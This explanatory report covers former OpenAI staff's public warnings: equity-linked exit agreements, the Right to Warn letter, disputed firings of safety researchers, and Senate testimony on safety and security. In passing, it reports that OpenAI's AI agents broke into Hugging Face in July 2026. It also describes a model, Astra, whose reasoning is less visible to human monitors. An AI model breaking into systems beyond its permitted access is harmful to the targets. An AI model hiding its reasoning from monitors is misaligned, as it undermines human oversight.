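# Former OpenAI employees' public warnings about the company's leadership and accountability

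## OpenAI's exit agreements and Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Building such systems costs more than donors would give, and in March 2019, according to an OpenAI timeline, it announced a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit. Investors could earn returns up to a limit. The charity's board governed the whole organization, an arrangement called nonprofit control that OpenAI later restructured.

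In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees protested, and Altman arranged to take most of them to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Within days he had his job back, and much of the board resigned. The departures and warnings of 2024 followed:

- **15 February:** William Saunders resigns from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people.
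- **April:** OpenAI fires Leopold Aschenbrenner of the same team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigns.
- **Mid-May:** The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, leave. Leike publicly criticises OpenAI's priorities, and the company dissolves the team.
- **17 May:** The news site Vox reveals the terms that OpenAI imposed on departing staff. Altman apologises the next day.
- **4 June:** Thirteen current and former AI company employees publish the "Right to Warn" letter.
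- **July:** Whistleblowers complain about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.
- **26 August:** Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports Kokotajlo's count that AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16.
- **17 September:** Saunders testifies before a Senate subcommittee.

### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI employees often receive most of their pay as equity, in the form of "units" in a holding company called Aestas Management Company. The units vest over time, meaning that employees earn them in stages on a schedule set in their contract. Vested equity is therefore pay for work already done, and technology workers tend to think the company can no more take it back than last month's salary. But because OpenAI is a private company, holders can turn their units into cash only when it arranges a sale, known as a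 tender offer.

In a covering letter with the exit agreement, OpenAI (2024) confirmed the resignation, ended vesting on the last working day and invoked a term from the original equity grant. The term required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units." In ordinary legal usage, a release of claims is a promise not to sue. Employees had accepted the term when they joined, and few seem to have given it much thought.

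OpenAI then sent them a document titled "General Release". Signers gave up the right to sue over wrongful termination, retaliation, unpaid bonuses and much else. Under paragraph 14, they also promised not to make any "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This non-disparagement clause has no exception for true statements and no end date. It covers criticism of OpenAI's officers, directors and investors as well as of the company.

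Paragraph 10 required the signer to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and made the signer liable if any of them talked. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, wrote in her first report, as quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that merely acknowledging the agreement existed was a violation. The 2024 text mentions only the terms and the settlement amount, so a lawyer might have argued for a narrower reading, but few former employees were likely to risk their savings to test it. One of them, quoted by Fortune (2024), had signed a little over a year earlier and also described a ban on disclosing the agreement itself. He wrote that he had signed only to keep his equity.

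Companies sometimes pay departing staff for silence, usually with extra severance money. OpenAI's release instead offered signers only what they had already earned. Under paragraph 1, the employee "will retain all equity Units" already vested.

The timetable added pressure because the letter gave 60 days, but the release became void unless the employee signed within seven. Piper obtained emails in which departing staff asked for more time to find a lawyer. *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (Piper, 2024), her second report, published in Vox, quotes an OpenAI representative's reply to one of them: "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity." The representative added that the company was doing things by the book. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and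 unusual".

Under paragraph 11 of the agreement, OpenAI could still recover the equity and its legal costs from a former employee who had signed, if it established that the person had broken the terms. Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco rather than to a jury.

OpenAI had two ways to press departing employees to sign its exit papers, and threatening to cancel their equity units was the more direct. After one former employee refused the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach. In the later papers that Piper reviewed, it did not threaten to cancel his units but warned that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would own the units but have no way to sell them. For someone whose wealth is in a private company, that is close to losing them, at least until the company goes public or reverses its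 decision.

Under the holding company's incorporation documents, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. The documents also allowed OpenAI to reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and to decide who could take part in tender offers. When Piper asked whether OpenAI had excluded people from sales as a penalty or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not say what would happen to someone who refused to sign.

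### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022. In a statement of 4 June 2024, reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that he had hoped the company would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but that it "never made this pivot". He also told The New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but nothing much changed. Kokotajlo is the only source for this conversation. By April 2024 he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly in its attempt to build AGI, and he resigned.

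In a forum thread that a user called simeon_c started to raise money for him, Kokotajlo explained that he had declined to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI in future. He was not yet sure what he would want to say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a little. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited what he could say, but he had avoided any additional obligation on leaving.

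In the same thread he estimated the equity at "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He confirmed to another user that for every $15 the family had in other assets, it had held $85 in OpenAI units. The units were hard to value, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, put the sum at $2 million or more.

That interview gives the best account of why so few others refused. Several of Kokotajlo's friends had signed on their last day without reading the papers through. The warning about equity was at the top, and the promise not to criticise came a couple of pages later. He thought many of those who did notice it probably reasoned that they could sign and criticise OpenAI later anyway, because it would never dare to sue. He and his wife had found that argument powerful too. He did not know whether such clauses were standard in the industry, and he took some legal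 advice. He recalled being more afraid throughout than he needed to be. The money mattered less to him than the percentage suggests. Two years at OpenAI had left the family comfortable, and he expected AI to transform the world by about the end of the decade, so a larger fortune seemed less useful.

Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he could not sign the exit agreement because he thought the policy unethical. By his account, the company accepted this and they parted ways.

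Kokotajlo kept his vested equity, although many accounts from that spring state that he gave it up. He said so himself in the forum thread, believing at the time that he had lost nearly all of his family's wealth. But he had resigned in April, so his 60 days had not run out when OpenAI abandoned the rule on 22 May, and by the end of the month he had confirmed that he still held his vested units. He later told Patel that the affair "ended up working out better than I expected". He contrasted his case with that of Aschenbrenner, who had no vested equity, turned down an offer of some in exchange for signing and, as Kokotajlo understood it, did lose it.

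### What Altman knew

On 18 May 2024, Altman responded to the first Vox report in a post on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not people signed an exit agreement. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been there. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

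The published evidence supports Altman on the clawbacks. Neither Piper nor the former employees she quotes describe a case in which OpenAI cancelled someone's vested units. This defence is weaker than it looks, however, because the threat of cancellation puts pressure on people when they are deciding whether to sign. Most signed, so OpenAI had no need to carry it out.

Altman's statement about what he knew is harder to reconcile with the documents. The holding company's incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, contain the 60-day rule and the power to shut people out of sales. Piper found three signatures on the signature page, all Altman's. She asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge and whether they contradicted his public statement. The company answered neither question directly. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress and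 promised to do better.

Kwon had been more forthcoming with staff in an internal message that leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019, that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and that the delay was his responsibility. Altman had also written that the team had been fixing the standard paperwork for "the past month or so". Both statements put the discovery at about mid-April, close to the time of Kokotajlo's refusal. But in emails from that spring, OpenAI representatives were still telling people that their equity depended on signing.

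A signature generally binds the signer legally to the whole document, whether or not they read it. Altman's signature shows that he had the text in front of him and every opportunity to learn what it contained, and that the company exercised these powers on his authority. It does not show that he read the clause or understood how the staff who handled departures would use it. Chief executives sign long corporate documents drafted by lawyers, and many do not read them closely. Piper also reports that the documents Altman signed contained a release requirement but no ban on criticism. The ban was in the General Release, whose signature block names Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman could therefore have known that departing employees had to sign a release without knowing that it barred them from criticizing the company for life.

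Kwon's position is weaker because his name is on the covering letter as general counsel, OpenAI's chief lawyer at the time. The letter is short and says in plain English that departing employees had to sign the exit agreement to keep their vested units, so he can hardly claim that the term was buried in an appendix.

The most direct accusation came in 2025, in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move toward a for-profit structure. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee who had moved to its rival Anthropic, filed a declaration supporting a brief by twelve former staff. He accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known about the non-disparagement agreements and how involved he had been in them. A false declaration can lead to a perjury charge, which lends weight to Markov's account of what he saw and heard, but he could only infer what Altman was thinking.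 The declaration adds a former insider's judgement to the signed papers, but it does not prove that Altman knew what they contained.

The trial also did not settle whether Altman knew about the equity terms in the exit papers. In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the legal deadline, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports. Musk announced that he would appeal. On the evidence so far, Altman was responsible for the equity terms and could have known about them, but his statement that he did not know has been neither proved nor disproved.

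### The remedy and its limits

On 22 May 2024, the day of Piper's second report, OpenAI announced that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees who had already agreed to it. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," it added. It then wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the papers.

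The release did not apply where the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Mutual clauses are usually negotiated individually, so they may well bind some people who left on bad terms or from senior posts. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Bloomberg reported the day after the announcement that the company was releasing a majority of its past employees. Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had told people it did not intend to enforce the old clauses, which is much weaker than revoking them. OpenAI could later change its mind, and that would matter to a cautious person with millions at stake.

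The larger omission Piper identified was that, when she published, OpenAI had not promised never to exclude people from tender offers for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. Former staff still depend on OpenAI's arrangements to sell their equity. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) interviewed a researcher named Ho, who had just left to start a company and whose vested OpenAI equity was locked up. "It's this huge proportion of my net worth," he said, and he was worried about what would happen to it. Nothing in his case suggests a penalty for speaking out, but a person in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even without a non-disparagement clause.

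The complaint to the SEC raised the separate issue of whether the agreements had broken the law. Federal rules forbid companies from impeding anyone who wants to report possible securities violations to the SEC, and a confidentiality agreement can break those rules. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that anonymous whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of making staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

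The complaint was about several kinds of agreement, and the 2024 release supports it only in part. Paragraph 5 expressly allows the signer to give information to any state or federal agency, which counts against the charge about consent. But paragraph 12 forbids any disclosure of proprietary information without written permission from the chief operating officer, and it does not repeat the exemption. The terms about money are even less clear. The signer waives any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues claims on the signer's behalf, and any further recovery from OpenAI for taking part in an investigation. SEC awards come from a government fund, so a lawyer could argue that they fall outside both waivers, but a departing researcher with seven days to decide might not have read the terms that way.

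In September 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over a similar term. Monolith's separation agreements allowed former employees to report to the government but made them give up any award for doing so.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, took up the complaint. On 1 August 2024 he wrote to Altman asking for OpenAI's current employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements, as proof that the company had changed them. As far as is publicly known, the SEC has neither penalised OpenAI over the exit agreements nor cleared it.

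## The right to warn, and the firings that test it

Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit agreement so that he could still criticise OpenAI. He did so on 4 June 2024, when he and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the companies building the most advanced AI.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff. Five former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two others who had left. Four current employees are too few to prove much about the atmosphere at the company, but their anonymity fits the fear of retaliation that the signatories describe. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of the rival developer Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there.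 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most senior researchers, endorsed the letter.

### The argument and the four commitments

The signatories start from risks that AI companies have themselves acknowledged, from misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction. They hope that scientists, policymakers and the public can guide the companies toward reducing these risks. But the companies hold most of the information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In mid-2024 they had weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The signatories did not believe that special forms of corporate governance could change this, a doubt that applies to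 OpenAI's nonprofit control.

Without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account. Confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be at fault. Whistleblower law offers little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and a researcher who thinks a new model is dangerous usually has no illegal act to report.

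The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risk, and not to retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism and let staff raise such concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
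4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most contentious. The signatories accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. Until a company has such a process, they want its staff to stay free to go to the public. A company can therefore reduce the risk of leaks by building a process that people trust. But the signatories do not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, so in practice the employee would decide first and the company would dispute it afterwards.

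The proposed remedy, a voluntary promise not to retaliate, also protects employees only if companies choose to keep it, which is a weakness if companies cannot be relied on to oversee themselves.

### Objections and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied mildly in public in June 2024, saying that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff and its board's new Safety and Security Committee. By then it had dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, which met part of the first commitment.

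The hotline is the best answer to the claim that staff have nowhere to go. It falls short of the second commitment, which would also give staff an anonymous route to regulators and an independent body. A concern can also reach executives through an internal channel and still change nothing. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress, according to which two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

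An obvious objection to the premise about money is that a company whose model causes serious harm can expect lawsuits and lost customers. That gives it a good reason to prevent harms that are visible and easy to trace, but a weaker reason to slow down over a risk that falls mostly on other people while competitors press ahead.

Trade secrets and security are a more serious difficulty. A description of how a model's safeguards fail can help someone defeat them, and rivals and foreign governments would pay well for details of its design. This is a strong reason not to publish such information but a weak reason to withhold it from a regulator who can read it in confidence, so it counts mainly against the fourth commitment. These concerns also don't explain every delay in disclosure. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI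 disclosed the July break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Another incident went undisclosed for weeks until outside investigators found it.

Employees can also be wrong. Most see only part of a company's work, some leave with grievances, and people who join safety teams tend to be more worried about AI than their colleagues. The signatories' argument requires only that staff warnings deserve a hearing, and a board or regulator can check a mistaken warning with little effort. The case for the letter is weakest for public leaks, because nobody can take them back.

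### What later law has changed

A California law has made two of the letter's premises partly out of date. SB 53, the AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They can no longer choose freely what to reveal, although they still write the frameworks themselves.

The law also forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports.

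This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer outside the safety teams who notices something alarming gains little. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who supervise them or can deal with the problem. The protection does not extend to reports made to journalists, the public or an outside research group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

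Under SB 53, an employee has to show that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This is a sensible way to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline, including in cases the law does not cover.

Federal law has changed less. Senator Grassley, who had taken up the SEC complaint, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report serious dangers to the public or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Such protection was still a proposal on 20 August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to widen the bills before it.

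They gave a recent example of how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders have no way to tell whose account is true.

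### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave his account of his April 2024 firing in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published the same day as the letter. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". He feared foreign actors could steal the company's algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful.

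A few weeks later, he said, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed management about security. Management made clear that it was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months after his warning. Before the firing, a lawyer asked him for his views on AGI, including how secure it should be and whether government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing when the board removed Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

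OpenAI's main stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He had written a document on preparedness, safety and security measures and shared it with three outside researchers, which Mowshowitz places about six months before the firing. Aschenbrenner described it as a brainstorming document from which he had removed anything sensitive, and said that sharing such drafts was normal at OpenAI then. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that this was no secret, because OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, within four years.

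After an internal investigation, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information first reported the firings, according to Silicon UK. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer in June 2024, but in July it told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure.

Both sides accept that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns and that OpenAI fired him. They disagree about whether the document he shared contained anything confidential, and above all about what part the memo played in the firing. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the memo. If someone at OpenAI said that, the firing was retaliation even if he also broke a rule, because by the company's own reasoning it would only have warned him for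 breaking the rule. But the public evidence for the remark is his own account, which he did not give under oath.

The board's job was to supervise OpenAI's managers on behalf of a charity, and it could hardly do that if those managers decided what it heard. OpenAI could argue that staff should go through their managers before writing to directors, as many companies expect, but that would be a poor defence here.

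The written warning, the notes of the dismissal meeting and the shared document would do much to settle the matter, as would evidence of how OpenAI treated other people who sent similar drafts outside the company. Izmailov's case might also help. If OpenAI fired him for comparable sharing, and he had sent nothing to the board, the leak looks more like a sufficient reason on its own.

The letter's third commitment would have covered the memo, since it would allow staff to take risk-related concerns to the board. It fits the shared document less well, because Aschenbrenner was circulating ideas to other researchers, which differs from reporting a concern to an independent organisation. Protection would also depend on whether he really had removed everything sensitive. SB 53 did not yet exist. The proposed federal act would probably protect a memo about the theft of model weights.

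### The October 2026 firings

Two and a half years later, OpenAI again dismissed safety researchers after investigating their contacts with outsiders. The investigation began after The Information published an article on 1 September 2026 about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security team called in Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin reports that the company found their chats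 with him were set to delete messages automatically.

OpenAI fired all three on 1 October. The timing was awkward because Altman had said on 12 September that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea", and two days before the firings OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent evaluator.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang managed programmes on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each gave their own account on X.

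| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation | His messages to METR and the policy in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on cross-company commitments to keep models monitorable, in discussion with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing materials | The materials he shared and his exchanges with his managers |
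| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | IT had not removed access she once needed for recruiting; she opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes | The mailbox log and her requests to IT |

All three deny being The Information's source and say the article damaged their efforts to agree on limits for models that humans cannot monitor. That is a fair argument that they had no motive to leak, although someone alarmed by a hidden design might also want to expose it. Their letter does not mention Greenblatt or Signal.

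They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and publicly recommit to open discussion with outside researchers, including by setting clear rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which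 an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the employees' recommendations and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose the specific violations. METR declined to comment to NPR.

Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety researchers or that Balesni shared materials with some of them. Wang herself says she opened a message meant for an executive. The argument is over whether anyone passed on confidential information and whether the rules were clear. A dated copy of the policies would show whether they were clear, as OpenAI says, or whether the company was working them out "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation, as Korbak and colleagues say.

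The disappearing messages are the strongest published point in OpenAI's favour. They prevent an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider, and people doing sensitive work should expect it to ask about them. But many security-minded people use them routinely, and they do not show that anyone leaked anything. Contact with Redwood was not improper in itself either, since OpenAI had let Redwood researchers, alongside METR, examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident.

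Turner and colleagues, who include advocates for AI whistleblowers, accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for doing so. They may be right about Korbak, but they rely on his account of why he was fired, which OpenAI disputes. A better test is whether the company would have dismissed an engineer with no record of safety advocacy for the same messages or email mistake. If it has overlooked such lapses before, its explanation looks much weaker.

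The Right to Warn commitments would have given the three only limited help. The third commitment comes closest to covering Korbak and Balesni, because METR and Redwood are independent organisations with relevant expertise. But its signatories had in mind employees raising concerns, whereas these two describe routine cooperation that their jobs required. Whether the exception for trade secrets applies also depends on the disputed facts. None of the four commitments covers opening an email by accident. If one of the three had been The Information's source, the fourth commitment would have applied only after other processes had failed.

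SB 53 has a similar gap. The three may well count as protected employees because they were safety staff, but the law does not protect conversations with METR or Redwood. They would have to show that OpenAI fired them at least partly for warnings they gave inside the company or to the authorities.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November but could not compel an answer. A full reply on what the three shared would be the first public evidence of whether OpenAI was enforcing a rule or punishing dissent.

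## What Jan Leike and William Saunders said about safety

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Jan Leike, who co-led it, explained his departure on X in May 2024, and William Saunders, a former member, testified to the Senate that September. Saunders had reported to Leike for much of his time at OpenAI, so their accounts corroborate each other less than accounts from separate parts of the company would.

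### Leike's statement

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. He said his team had sometimes struggled for computing power in recent months, and its research was getting harder to do. He added that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the whole statement, noticed that Leike never mentions Altman in it.

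Leike almost certainly did disagree with his colleagues, since he was an executive describing his own arguments with them. But he named no decision that he had opposed, and executives commonly disagree about priorities. A sceptic might also hold it against him that he joined Anthropic, a rival, soon afterwards.

Leike's complaint about computing power is easier to check. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. Leike did not accuse the company of breaking this pledge, although Mowshowitz and many others read him that way. Zack Stein-Perlman, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that a fifth of the 2023 total might be a small amount by 2027, because OpenAI's computing power was growing exponentially. The wording also allowed OpenAI to provide most of the computing power late in the four years,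 so the team could have been short of it in early 2024 without the company breaking its pledge.

Later reporting makes that reading less plausible. In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said that its computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Saunders told the Senate under his own name that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". In August 2024, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the entire company, which is easier to meet because routine safety work on current products can count towards it. There is good evidence that the team lacked resources, but only OpenAI's own usage records could show whether it broke the pledge.

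Altman first responded to Leike by agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman then wrote in a longer joint post that the company had raised awareness of AGI's risks, had put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely, and would need to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They accepted that meeting their safety standard might delay releases. They did not address the team's computing power or the pledge, and Mowshowitz thought the post contained nothing new.

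Leike's claim about products and safety culture is his broadest complaint and the hardest to test. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different team, AGI Readiness, supported it under oath in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her testimony that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's reinstatement had less safety experience than those they replaced. In late 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team too. The company gave team members the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and left.

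OpenAI's lawyers, cross-examining Campbell, asked whether developing AI required massive computing power like Microsoft's. She acknowledged that commercial products needed it but said the mission did not necessarily. OpenAI can still reasonably argue that it needs revenue from products to pay for the advanced models it wants to study. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, quoting Business Insider, adds two points that helped OpenAI. Campbell thought that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety, and she had supported Altman's return in 2023, though only because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart.

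Readers can infer little about Campbell's evidence from the verdict against Musk. The judge had warned the lawyers early on that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

### What Saunders told the Senate

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years. On 17 September 2024, he and three other witnesses took an oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The oath gives weight to his account of what he saw, but it does not make his predictions more reliable.

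Saunders's most serious first-hand claim was about security. He said in the *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing has "employees" instead of "engineers", which is a slightly wider group. Saunders did not allege that anyone had stolen a model, and he gave no dates or technical details. A careful witness might well leave those out in public, but outsiders cannot check the claim without them.

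The closest support is Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo, though he belonged to the same team. The New York Times also reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before. This was a different kind of security failure, because the hacker took details from staff discussions but did not reach the systems that held the models.

Saunders concluded from his time at OpenAI that it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities, though he credited the company with pioneering some of that testing. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, asked about incentives, Saunders said OpenAI would start telling customers when a product would ship before deciding how much safety work to do, and that office politics affected the decision. He said the company was also reluctant to adopt more secure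 systems that might slow its researchers down.

Saunders's account of how a company can cut corners without anyone deciding to is believable, but he did not name a release where it happened. At the same hearing, Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board until November 2023, suggested GPT-4o, a model with a voice assistant. She said OpenAI launched it the day before a Google event, and that staff had raised concerns that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments before the launch. Toner had left the board before GPT-4o's release and was relying on public reports.

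Toner was also more cautious than Saunders. Senator Josh Hawley quoted Altman's 2023 assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tested new systems extensively and brought in external experts, and asked her whether it was accurate. She replied that one could accurately describe the company's work that way, but she was concerned about how much testing was enough and who decided. She had serious worries if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions of progress were right, and fewer if they were wrong.

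Saunders used OpenAI's o1 model, released a few days earlier, to show how fast the technology was moving. He testified that it was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI's own safety report, the *o1 System Card*, supports him. The company rated o1 a medium risk in this area, up from low for GPT-4o. But Saunders left out OpenAI's reassurances that such experts already knew a great deal, and that o1 could not enable a novice to make a weapon because it could not replace laboratory skills.

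His other example was less accurate. As a teenager he had trained for years for an international computer science competition, and he told senators that OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. The system scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. It passed the gold threshold, with about 362 points, only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. Matching an average contestant was still a striking advance, but his claim was premature in September 2024. An OpenAI system did reach a gold-medal score within the normal limits in 2025.

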